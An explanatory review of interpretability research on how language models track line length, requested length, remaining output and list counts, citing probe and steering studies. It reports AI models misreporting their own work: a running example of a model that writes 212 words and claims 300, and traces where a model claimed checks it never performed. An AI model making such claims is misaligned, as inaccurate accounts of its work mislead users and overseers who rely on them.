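Ordinary text can disturb the count too. Some of the counting heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the string "@@", which marks sections in files that list changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting from the marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well, and the newline prediction broke down. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings, most of which had a moderate effect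 and usually left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly, such as ">>" and "}}", mostly came from code or served as separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The same trick worked when the researchers directly asked the model to compare the lengths of two texts. Its answers were consistent with the count restarting at "@@". This suggests that the count behind line breaks can also influence an explicit answer about length. But the model only had to choose the shorter text. Gurnee and colleagues never asked it to state a character count, so their results don't show whether it could.

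### Why the first probes failed

Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching, and made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current token position and the line width. They had not expected the width to appear only at the newlines, and they had started with probes for a single direction. They learned which quantities to look for from the crosscoder features.

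In the 300/212 example, a probe trained on word counts might also do badly because the model tracks length in tokens or lines instead.

### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other teams have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe on each layer of seven models. The table gives the best layer for each model. The last column converts R² into a typical error, assuming counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150.

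| Model | Best layer | R² | Typical error (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 20 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 22 |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 35 |

The count is readable in all seven models, but much less precisely than in Haiku. It is also clearest later in the network, never in the first two layers. In the stronger models, three directions captured 94% to 98% of the variation between average activations, compared with six directions for 95% in Haiku. Part of the difference may come from the texts, since those used for Haiku had many widths and those used for the seven models had only one.

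Models whose character count was easier to decode did not always predict line breaks better. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², yet the smaller one predicted 36% of the newlines correctly and the larger one 64%. Size doesn't explain everything either, since GPT-2-XL is several times larger than Pythia-410m but predicted only 20% correctly. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more, especially how much wrapped text it contains.

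Their results are correlational. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also found a coil in three dimensions, at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and ran interventions on it. At a line width of 150, the model broke its lines an average of 7.6 characters too early. Removing the three main directions of the coil raised this to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect.

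By contrast, removing three directions chosen with probes had little effect at widths of up to 150, though it did more harm in wider lines. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model, which cut its average error over all widths from 13.5 characters to 4.6. When they copied the fine-tuned model's values along the probe's directions into the original model, the original's error fell only to 12.9. As with token position, the directions a probe reads may not be the ones the model mainly uses, even when both sets trace out a similar coil.

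Todd and colleagues also trained a copy solely to bring its internal count closer to an ideal coil, without correcting its output. The copy's error fell to 7.3 characters. Line breaks improved as the internal count became more regular, but much of the improvement came through changes outside the three directions they had targeted.

The coil also fits poorly beyond the range the researchers based it on. For counts from 20 to 150, an ideal coil explained 69% of the variation in the three dimensions they measured. When they extended the range to 300, it explained only 18%, because the activations did not loop around a second time. The model may represent larger counts in other directions, but a probe built on short lines could misread long ones.

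Gemma 3 4B departs further from the pattern in Haiku. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes tests on *Pride and Prejudice*, wrapped at 30 to 80 characters per line. A smooth spiral appeared only at layers 18 and 22 of 34. In the early layers, the points lay along a line and bunched up at one end. Yet interventions on the count had stronger effects in the first six layers, where there was no smooth spiral.

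The study also compared features with neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. Seven of the eight features with the clearest peaks at layer 20 matched a neuron that peaked at the same count. For Gemma at least, these features seem to correspond to real parts of the model, not only to the way a dictionary divides up a curve.

### From line widths to requested lengths

The model infers some limits, such as a line width, and users state others, such as 300 words. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found that a similar comparison handles both kinds in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Given requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", the model almost always hit targets below 11 words exactly. At 24 words, its median error was just under 4 words.

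To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched activations from a request for a shorter sentence into a request for a longer one. Patching the token "-word", which follows the number, made the model much more likely to produce the final word early. This worked only from about layer 4 to layer 18, so later tokens must have read the target by then. Three attention heads in layer 18, which the researchers call countdown heads, read from that token. One responds most in the earlier part of the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output is strongest just before the target length. The researchers identified these heads by the size of their outputs, not by switching them off.

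The same heads can also use a target length that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end at about the same point, and it stored the length at each string's closing mark. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. As in Haiku, positions and target lengths lie on two curves, which line up where the position reaches the target.

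The outputs of these heads also rose near the ends of table cells, DNA sequences and tweets quoted in news articles. In each case, the model counts towards a nearby limit. The controlled tests covered only short sentences and strings of 50 characters, so it is unclear whether the heads could track a target of 300 words. If they could, their combined signal should still be weak at word 212, with 88 words to go, so a reply that ended there would have stopped for some reason other than reaching its target.

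## How a model estimates how much it has left to write

The countdown heads in Llama count down to a limit given in the text. Most replies have no such limit. For example, a user who asks for the solution to a mathematics problem doesn't specify how many tokens it will take. Researchers can still estimate the number from the model's activations, even before the reply begins.

Such an estimate may be an expectation, where the activations reflect some property of the request, such as its difficulty, that tends to go with long replies, or a plan, which the model's own computation uses to decide when to stop. A record differs from both because it concerns text the model has already written. In the 300/212 example, the activations could hold an expectation of 280 tokens or a plan for 300 words before the reply starts, and a record of 212 words when it ends. The closing claim is about the finished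 text, so only a record is directly relevant to it.

### Predicting length to schedule requests

The first work on this question came from engineers who wanted to run models more cheaply. A server often processes several requests as a batch, and short replies are held up until the longest one finishes. Grouping requests with replies of similar length avoids this, but it requires predicting the lengths in advance.

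In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) gave each model they tested 175 instructions and told it to estimate the number of words in its response first. In one condition, the model wrote its response directly below the estimate. In the other, they compared the estimate with the model's separate response to the original instruction, so the estimate couldn't influence the text.

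| Model | Error with the estimate in view (words) | Error with the estimate kept apart (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 |

GPT-4's estimates of its response length appear accurate only when the estimate is in its context as it writes. Zheng and colleagues think GPT-4 adjusted its response to fit the estimate, which would make the estimate a plan rather than a prediction. When GPT-4 wrote a response without the estimate in context, the estimate was off by 100 words. For Vicuna, a smaller model, the estimate had little effect on response length even when it was in context.

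A small network using Vicuna-7B's activations predicted output length with an error of 73, compared with 193 for the model's written estimates. Fine-tuning the model to write these estimates reduced their error to 63, so the original error was at least partly due to the model's training.

More recent comparisons show the same gap. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small networks, called probes, to predict response length from the activations at the end of the prompt, and compared these predictions with the models' own estimates. Estimates from models without chat training barely correlated with the true lengths. Chat models did slightly better, but still much worse than the probes. However, the researchers asked for estimates in tokens, and Zheng and colleagues had found that models estimate length more reliably in words.

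Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, measured the gap in tokens. On a set of everyday instructions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 250 tokens on average. A small network reading its activations missed by 46.8 tokens, while the model's stated estimates missed by 285.1, more than if it had estimated zero every time. A separate language model that read only the prompt missed by 102.9 tokens, so an outside reader who knows what kinds of request get long replies can form much of the same expectation.

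Other systems update the forecast as the model writes. In *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024), Shahout, Malach and colleagues read a middle layer of Llama-3-8B after every token to predict which of ten bins, each about 51 tokens wide, the remaining length fell into. They combined each prediction with the earlier ones, using a rule that the remaining length falls by one with every token. The final forecasts had an error 2.66 times lower than forecasts from the prompt alone, but the improvement doesn't come entirely from the model's activations, because the researchers' program supplies the rule.

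*When Will the Tokens End?* (Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues, 2025) combined the activations of layers 8 to 15 in a graph network, which treats each layer as a node linked to all the others. The network predicted the remaining length with an average error of 9.5 to 25.4 tokens, depending on the model, and the error shrank towards the end of the reply. The paper concluded that models keep an implicit sense of "how much is left". But most of Llama's replies in the study had no more than 150 tokens, and without a simple baseline, an error of 25 tokens is hard to judge. The graph network could also have computed part of the estimate itself.

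### Two linear probes and two baselines

Merzouk and colleagues addressed both problems by using linear probes and comparing them with explicit baselines. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Remaining length is again r = T − t, where T is the reply's last position and t is the current one.

The first probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the total length, T̂. The second uses the activations at each position t to predict the remaining length. Both probes use the activations of all layers together. The baselines are the dataset's median and a countdown from the first probe's estimate, T̂ − t.

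The countdown is a baseline for testing whether the estimate improves during writing. Suppose the first probe predicts 330 tokens for the 280-token reply in the example. At token 140, the countdown gives 190 tokens remaining when there are actually 140. It stays 50 tokens too high throughout the reply. The second probe can beat the countdown only if the activations during writing contain some correction to the first estimate.

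On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's average errors were 70.2 tokens for the median, 44.0 for the countdown and 36.6 for the second probe. The table divides each error by the median's error, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

| Task given to Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown from the first estimate | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 0.04 | 0.04 |
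| Counting up to a given number | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts-1k) | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Short factual questions (TriviaQA) | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The best result is on counting down, with an error of 4.4 tokens compared with 117.8 for the median. It is also the least surprising, because when a model counting down from 200 reaches 57, that number directly shows how much is left. Even at the end of the prompt, the model is about to write "200", so its activations there probably contain that number in an easily readable form. When the model counts up, its first number is always 0, so the probe has to rely on other information about the target.

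The second probe clearly beats the countdown on both mathematics sets and on the factual questions. On the multiple-choice and long reasoning problems it does very slightly worse, so reading the activations during writing gave no improvement there over a first estimate and a token counter.

An error of about 40 tokens is smaller than the shortfall in the example where the model was asked for 300 words and wrote 212. At that reply's rate of 1.32 tokens per word, 300 words would take 396 tokens, 116 more than the model wrote. If the probes were as accurate on such a text, they might show before the first word that the reply was likely to fall short. This is untested, because none of the seven datasets included requests for a set number of words.

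### What the probes add to the wording of the prompt

Long or complicated questions tend to get long answers, so a probe could predict length from traces of the question even if the model makes no estimate. Merzouk and colleagues therefore trained a separate predictor on the visible features of the GSM8K prompts, namely their length in tokens, words and characters, and which words they contained. It predicted the total length of Llama's replies with an error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median and 42.3 for the first probe. Visible features account for about half of the probe's advantage over the median.

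Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. The researchers had Llama answer each question ten more times, choosing tokens at random as usual. A typical answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time, so a probe that reads only those activations cannot predict which answer will be longer. Measured against that limit, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the median, and the visible features achieved 34%.

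To check what the second probe was tracking, the researchers also trained a copy on shuffled data, in which each reply kept its own set of remaining lengths but in random order. The copy could learn which replies were long but not how far along they were, and its error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on correct data in the same run. Knowing only the position wouldn't be enough either. An estimate that subtracts the position from the median total length is off by the same amount at every token of a reply, and by an average of 58.7 tokens over the test questions. The probe must combine some information about progress with some information about the particular reply.

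The activations could carry that information about progress even if the model kept no estimate of how many tokens remain, because they would reflect the structure of the text. Solutions to mathematics problems have a recognisable structure, and a sentence that begins "Therefore, the answer is" usually comes near the end.

### Uneven transfer between datasets

If the probes read a general signal for remaining length, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. The next table shows how well Llama's probes did on datasets they weren't trained on. Each figure is again the probe's error divided by the error from always predicting the test dataset's median.

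| Trained on | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Counting down | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The probes trained on counting do worse than the median on every natural-language dataset. Merzouk and colleagues suggest this is because one number in the prompt fixes the length in counting tasks, so a probe can use any direction that varies with that number, even if it is unrelated to length elsewhere. Natural questions vary more, so a probe trained on them has to use something that works across many of them.

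Transfer in the other direction is better but inconsistent. The probe trained on long reasoning problems beats the median on both counting tasks, but on school mathematics its error is 54% larger than the median's. The probe trained on school mathematics fails on both counting tasks. These results are consistent with a signal that is partly shared between tasks and partly task-specific. A researcher therefore can't rely on a probe trained on mathematics to measure the remaining length of a 300-word essay.

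### The jump at "Wait"

Models sometimes reject an answer they have just written and start again, often with the word "Wait". If the activations hold an estimate of the remaining length that updates as the model writes, the estimate should rise at that point, because the model now has more to write. Merzouk and colleagues looked for this rise in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that restarts in this way more often on GSM8K.

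In one reply, the model had written an age in bold, and a few tokens before it wrote "Wait", the decoded count of remaining tokens had fallen below 10, as if the reply were nearly over. At "Wait", the count rose from 71 to 277, and it stayed near 200 or above as the model continued with "that can't be right". The true remaining length was 802 tokens, so the estimate moved in the right direction but was still far too low.

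The researchers found 55 such events. On average, the decoded count rose by 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at other tokens in similar places, where a perfect countdown would fall by one token per step. The count rose in 95% of the events. However, 53 of the 55 events came from replies in which the probe was least accurate.

The comparison tokens matched the events in position and in the probe's accuracy, but they were different words. In the training data, "Wait" usually comes before a long stretch of text, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever that word appears. The readings stayed high at the following words, which makes this less likely, but attention could have carried information about "Wait" forward. Researchers could test this explanation with sentences in which the same token has another meaning, such as "Wait times at the clinic average 20 minutes".

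### Making replies longer or shorter

Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama by adding the second probe's direction to the residual stream as the model solved the GSM8K problems. They stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens. The table shows the average reply length in tokens. Positive steering strengths should make replies longer and negative ones shorter.

| Layer | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
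| 8 | 22 | 145 | 232 | 202 | 862 |
| 16 | 58 | 166 | 230 | 798 | 1,023 |
| 24 | 155 | 213 | 227 | 240 | 283 |

Steering at layer 24 changed the length smoothly from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering, and the text stayed fairly normal by the unsteered model's standard. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were still correct. The effects were less regular at earlier layers. A strength of +4 shortened replies at layer 8 but made two thirds of them reach the length limit at layer 16. Merzouk and colleagues chose to highlight layer 24 after seeing all these results.

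They did not run the same test with random directions of the same size, so other directions might change the length as well. Steering at layer 24 changed the length smoothly, with shorter replies in one direction and longer ones in the other, which is some evidence against that. A sharper test would compare the change in the decoded count with the change in reply length. If the model uses that count, steering that raises it by 50 tokens should make the reply about 50 tokens longer.

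The study also leaves out every reply that reached the limit, since its true length is unknown. This removed less than 0.5% of the replies on GSM8K but 31% to 37.5% on the long reasoning problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about replies that run much longer than expected.

### Do the models plan?

Researchers disagree about what to call these findings. Dong and colleagues define response planning so that a model has planned any property of its response that a probe can predict from the prompt's activations. By that definition, the models plan the length of their responses. They leave open whether the activations influence the text. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate.

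The best evidence for a plan comes from reasoning models, which write a long stretch of thinking before the final answer and mark the end of the thinking with a special token. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes at the point just before the thinking begins. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the predicted number of thinking tokens correlated at more than 0.8 with the true number.

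They then looked for a direction in the activations that controls this number. The mathematics problems came in five levels of difficulty. The researchers averaged the activations for each level and subtracted the easiest level's average from the other four, which gave four vectors. These pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and were longer for harder problems, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking tokens each level needed.

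Subtracting a fraction of the average vector shortened the thinking without changing the length of the final answer, but it generally made the models less accurate. Adding the vector lengthened the thinking and sometimes improved accuracy. The vector also changed the score of the token that ends the thinking, so it influences when the model stops thinking.

The direction therefore exists before the model starts to write, and changing it changes how much the model writes. But Sheng and colleagues built it from differences in difficulty, so the model may represent only how hard the problem seems. A problem that seems hard may lead it to try more approaches and check more steps, which would make the thinking longer even if nothing in the activations represented a number of tokens. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using problems that are easy but take long to write out, such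 as listing every prime number below 500.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) studied how far a model had progressed through its thinking rather than how long the thinking was. They labelled each thinking token with its relative position, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and trained a linear probe to predict this position from the last layer of two DeepSeek-R1 models. The predicted position rose as the thinking went on and dropped when the model began to check its answer by another method. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lowered the prediction, while "right", "so" and "okay" raised it.

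Progress can be converted into remaining length if the position is known:

r = t(1 − p)/p

At token 140, if the fraction of the output already written (p) is 0.5, 140 tokens remain. If the probe estimates p as 0.4, the estimate of remaining tokens is 210, and if it estimates p as 0.6, the estimate is 93. A probe can therefore track progress fairly well but still give a poor estimate of the remaining length.

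When the researchers added the progress direction to the activations, the models finished sooner. With a limit of 512 tokens, the larger model solved 100 of 420 competition problems, up from 36. With 2,048 tokens, it solved 284, up from 278, so most of the benefit came from finishing within the limit.

Eisenstadt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use the progress signal to control their thinking. The design of the experiment suggests another explanation. They changed only the last layer, after all attention was complete. If U is the matrix of the output layer and θ the progress direction, the token scores become (apart from a rescaling step):

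U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ

The added term αUθ is the same at every position, so it raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary by a fixed amount. If it raises the score of "so" and lowers that of "wait", the model will recheck its answers less often and finish earlier, even if it never uses an estimate of its progress.

### What makes a reasoning model stop

In *The Termination Circuit*, a forum post from July 2026, a researcher found that Qwen3-1.7B's end token stayed very unlikely throughout the thinking. Its score then jumped in a single step, when the model wrote a sentence with its final answer. The researcher had been looking for a gradual rise, which one would expect if the model planned for a certain number of tokens and that plan affected its decision to stop.

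When that sentence was copied into an earlier part of the thinking, at a point where the model could already give the right answer if forced to, the end token became the top choice in 94% of cases. The figure was 8% when the sentence contained a different number, and 16% when the correct sentence was placed before the model had settled on its answer. The model seems to stop when it has written an answer that matches the one it has computed.

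No single direction made the model stop at an ordinary point in its thinking, but copying the complete internal state from the real stopping point did so in about 99% of cases. These results are evidence against a simple countdown in this model. They are compatible with those of Sheng and colleagues if a model starts its answer later when a problem seems harder, but the two studies used different models and nobody has tested the connection.

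A model can also have a lot left to write after it has settled on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer a model would give if interrupted, and found that about half of the thinking tokens came after that answer stopped changing. When a probe predicts that much text remains, that text may therefore be a long explanation or a series of checks on an answer the model has already settled on.

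All of this concerns mathematics and similar problems, where reaching an answer can signal the end. An essay has no such answer, so its natural stopping point might be a concluding paragraph. A model asked for 300 words could stop there at word 212, regardless of how long it had expected the essay to be.

### Why an estimate of the remainder is not a record

The total length of a reply is the sum of what the model has written and what remains:

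T = t + r

When the model writes the closing claim of "300 words" in the example, about 5 tokens remain. The same number would remain if the reply had the full 396 tokens that 300 words require. A perfect reading of r at that point is 5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two replies. All the information about the total is now in t, the record.

The earlier estimate of the total is still available as the model writes, because attention can reach the end of the prompt from any later position. Suppose a probe there predicts a reply of 280 tokens. This would show that the activations pointed to a short reply before the model wrote anything. But those activations don't change once they are computed, so the probe would still predict 280 tokens if chance had led the model to write 396. A plan can be inaccurate in the same way, since a model can plan 300 words and write 212.

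Researchers can use this difference to tell a record from an expectation or a plan by replacing the model's reply with one of another length and reading the activations at its end. A record should change to match the new reply, while an estimate from the prompt should stay the same. *LARFT* (2026) makes a related comparison, with one probe at the first token of the reply and another at the last. Of the signals described so far, the count of generated tokens that Moon and colleagues decoded is the closest to a record of a whole reply, though they tested only single-sentence summaries and counted tokens rather than words.

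## How a model counts the items in a list

To count the items in a finished list, a model needs a record of text that already exists. Researchers usually study this by giving the model a very simple list, such as "apple, apple, apple", and asking how many items it contains. The simple list makes the true count unambiguous, and the question makes the model state a count, so researchers can change the model's activations and check whether the stated count changes too.

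### Two ways to count with a fixed number of layers

A person might count apples by keeping a running tally and adding one for each apple. A recurrent network, an older design that passes a single state from token to token, can do the same for a list of any length. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that a transformer can't, because it can update a state only as many times as it has layers. At layer 5, the vector for the tenth apple can use layer 4's output for the ninth apple, but not layer 5's. Each step of the tally therefore requires another layer. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) concludes that a model with N layers could count this way up to about N, or perhaps a fixed multiple of N.

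Alternatively, a model can compute the total in one step. At the end of the list, an attention head attends to all the items, and an MLP turns the result into a number. But attention again averages instead of adding. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) points out that, without information about position, the strings "10" and "1100" give the same average because half the digits in each are ones. To convert a proportion into a count, the head needs another signal, such as the 1/t from a distinctive first token.

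| | Tally carried from item to item | Total gathered at the end |
|---|---|---|
| What an item's activations hold | The count up to that item | Only that it is an item |
| Effect of altering the last few items' activations | Counting continues from the altered value | The total changes by a few at most |
| What limits the count | The number of layers | The precision of the attention and the MLP |

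Altering the activations of a few items is a better test of whether the model passes a count from one item to the next than finding a running count at each item. The model could also produce a running count by computing the total at every item in parallel.

### Theoretical limits on gathering a total

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) worked out when a single attention layer can count how often the last token occurs in a text. In "a a b b a c c d a", the last token is "a", which occurs 4 times.

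Counting is easy if the model's vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, because each token can have its own dimension. The average of the nine vectors is (4, 2, 2, 1)/9, and an MLP can pick out the entry for "a" and multiply it by the length of the text. But real models have far more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions in their vectors, so tokens have to share dimensions and their counts interfere. Once the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, some texts of n tokens produce a counting error that grows at least as fast as √n.

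Another construction works with fewer dimensions:

1. The last "a" attends only to tokens identical to itself, so each of the c copies gets a weight of about 1/c.
2. A marker on the last position carries its weight, 1/c, into the head's output.
3. The MLP inverts 1/c to get c.

The inversion has the same weakness as the 1/t signal for position, because neighbouring large counts give almost the same value. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the number of units an MLP needs to tell all the counts apart grows in proportion to the length of the text. They show that models with many layers must also become more sensitive to small differences in the input as texts get longer.

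These results are growth rates, so they don't show whether a particular model will fail at 50 items or at 5,000. Training also matters. In tests of four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, all made larger errors on longer sequences. However, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included a lot of code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can in principle express any condition built from polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's. But checking a condition is a different task from stating a number, and the proof doesn't show that training would produce a model that can check these conditions.

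### A counter that updates at each item

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models keep a running count as they read lists of one to nine fruits, working mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. The logit lens was too noisy for numbers, so they built CountScope, a tool that copies the activations of one item into a short prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are. The model's answer shows which count the copied activations carry.

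When all the fruits were the same, each item's activations gave its position with a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. When the fruits were all different, the probability fell much sooner, to 0.57 at the fifth item and 0.12 at the ninth.

The commas did better, and most of them encoded the next item's number, so the comma after the third item gave 4. In lists of different fruits, the comma after the eighth item gave 9 with a probability of 0.90. When the researchers gave every comma the activations of the first one, accuracy fell by 0.75 for identical fruits and by 0.97 for mixed lists. The models therefore seem to count commas as a shortcut for counting fruits, but not all of them need the commas. With the commas removed from lists of identical fruits, Qwen2.5 still answered at least 97% of the questions correctly, while Llama 3 answered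 at most 25% correctly.

To find out whether each item builds on the one before, the researchers replaced the activations of the first k items in one list with those of the last k items in another. Suppose the other list has six items, the current list has five, and k is 2. The first two items now carry the counts 5 and 6. If the remaining three continue from there, the answer will be

6 + 5 − 2 = 9

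If the model computes the total at the end, it should still count five items. Hasani and colleagues scored the result by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one, so a complete switch would score 1. Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 for k = 2 and 0.71 for k = 3, which is strong evidence for a running tally.

These scores come from prompts with the question before the list. When the question came after it, the scores were only 0.10 to 0.16. The model may keep a clear tally only when the prompt has already specified a counting task. An instruction to write 300 words also comes before the text, but it isn't a request for a running count.

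The tally can also restart after a run of different items. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple was 4 rather than the full 6. A single different item between the two groups usually didn't reset it. The model's stated answer doesn't always come from the count at the last item. When the researchers replaced the last item's activations with those from a shorter list, the answer tended weakly towards the largest count still present in the list.

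Larger counts appeared only in deeper layers. The numbers from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28, roughly as expected if each step used one layer. A follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), avoided this dependence on depth by splitting long lists into short parts. The model counted each part separately and held the count at the part's last item, and accuracy recovered.

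### How far models can count

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured the limit in 205 models. Each prompt contained a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. The sequence started with one item and grew by one at a time, up to a maximum of 3,000.

They define counting capacity as the length at which a model stops giving the exact answer most of the time. To find it, they try every possible split in the series of right and wrong answers and choose the one that best fits the data, requiring that more than half the answers before it are right and fewer than half after it are. A single mistake therefore doesn't determine the capacity. In 284 of the 296 measurements (some models were tested both with and without reasoning), the model gave correct answers at lengths beyond its first mistake.

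The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity, so a model with a capacity of 100 would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about ten items.

Newer models count only slightly further. The median count was 35 for the four models from 2023 and 56 for those from 2026. Some model families got worse. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, but Claude Opus 4.7 counted only to about 157. Repeated tests of the same model usually gave similar results, although a single test could differ from the others by 20% to 30%.

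Counting capacity also depends on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's when commas separated them but only 19 when section signs (§) did, which is consistent with the finding that smaller models rely on separators. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbols, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity, while the choice of symbols explained 6%.

A model may keep part of the count after losing the rest. On lists longer than its capacity of about 350 items, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests, on lists of up to 479 items. However, this model reasons before answering, so the errors of 100 could be slips in its written reasoning.

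### Why reasoning doesn't raise the limit

Dai and Fan compared how far 77 models could count with and without writing out their reasoning. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models increased their capacity by more than half, and two lost more than a third.

The researchers attribute this to the items being identical. A model can write "20 so far", but nothing in the text shows which "a" the note refers to. Models do far better when each step has a name. Claude Sonnet 5 had a counting capacity of 89 but could follow a chain of 299 links in which each word pointed to another.

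Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the answer did not follow from the written steps. One model gave the wrong count for a list of 37 items and wrote that it had performed multiple checks, but its trace showed no counting.

The words of an essay are mostly different from one another, so a reasoning model could number them one by one. The median capacity of 50 therefore does not limit how many words a model can count in a written draft. That capacity is more relevant when a model states a length immediately, as in the closing line of the 300/212 example.

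### Reading the count in six open models

Dai and Fan then examined six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. These are their capacities for a's separated by commas, without reasoning:

| Model | Layers | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30 | 75 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 40 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 32 |

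The number of layers alone doesn't determine how many items a model can count. Llama has the most layers but the lowest capacity, while Gemma can count two and a half times as many items as it has layers. If these models keep a running count, it must be able to increase by several items per layer or start from an estimate that attention has already computed.

The researchers trained linear probes at four depths to read the count from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They scored each probe on counts that it had not seen in training. Within each model's capacity, the best readings came from early layers. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, this figure had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points. (Late layers can spoil the answer even on short lists, which *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation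 Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes to a routing failure, a subject for the next section.)

When a list was slightly longer than the model's capacity, the count decoded from the earliest layer rose by 0.3 to 0.5 for each extra item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. The count decoded from the last layer fell as the list grew in all six models. For example, if a model has a capacity of 40 and both probes are right at 40 items, then for a list of 48 items an early-layer probe with a slope of 0.4 would give about 43, and a last-layer probe with a slope of −1 would give 32.

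The probes' reading may fall even when the activations still hold the larger count, because the probes were trained only on lists within the model's capacity. Larger counts may lie on a curve that bends away from the line the probes learned, as character counts do, which would leave the information in another direction. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra could still recover the count with a linear readout when the two models they studied, each with about 30 billion parameters, answered wrongly. But the average activations for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for small counts, so a small disturbance could more easily turn one large count into the next.

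Lists of identical items also make it unclear what the probe detects. In "a, a, a, a", each extra item adds the same few tokens, so a probe that tracked length would do as well as one that tracked the number of items. Dai and Fan therefore mixed the target items with others. The number of targets and the total length lay along nearly perpendicular directions, which shows that the models represent them separately. But the models gave the right number of targets only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform lists. In all six models, a probe came within one item of the true count more often than the model stated it exactly.

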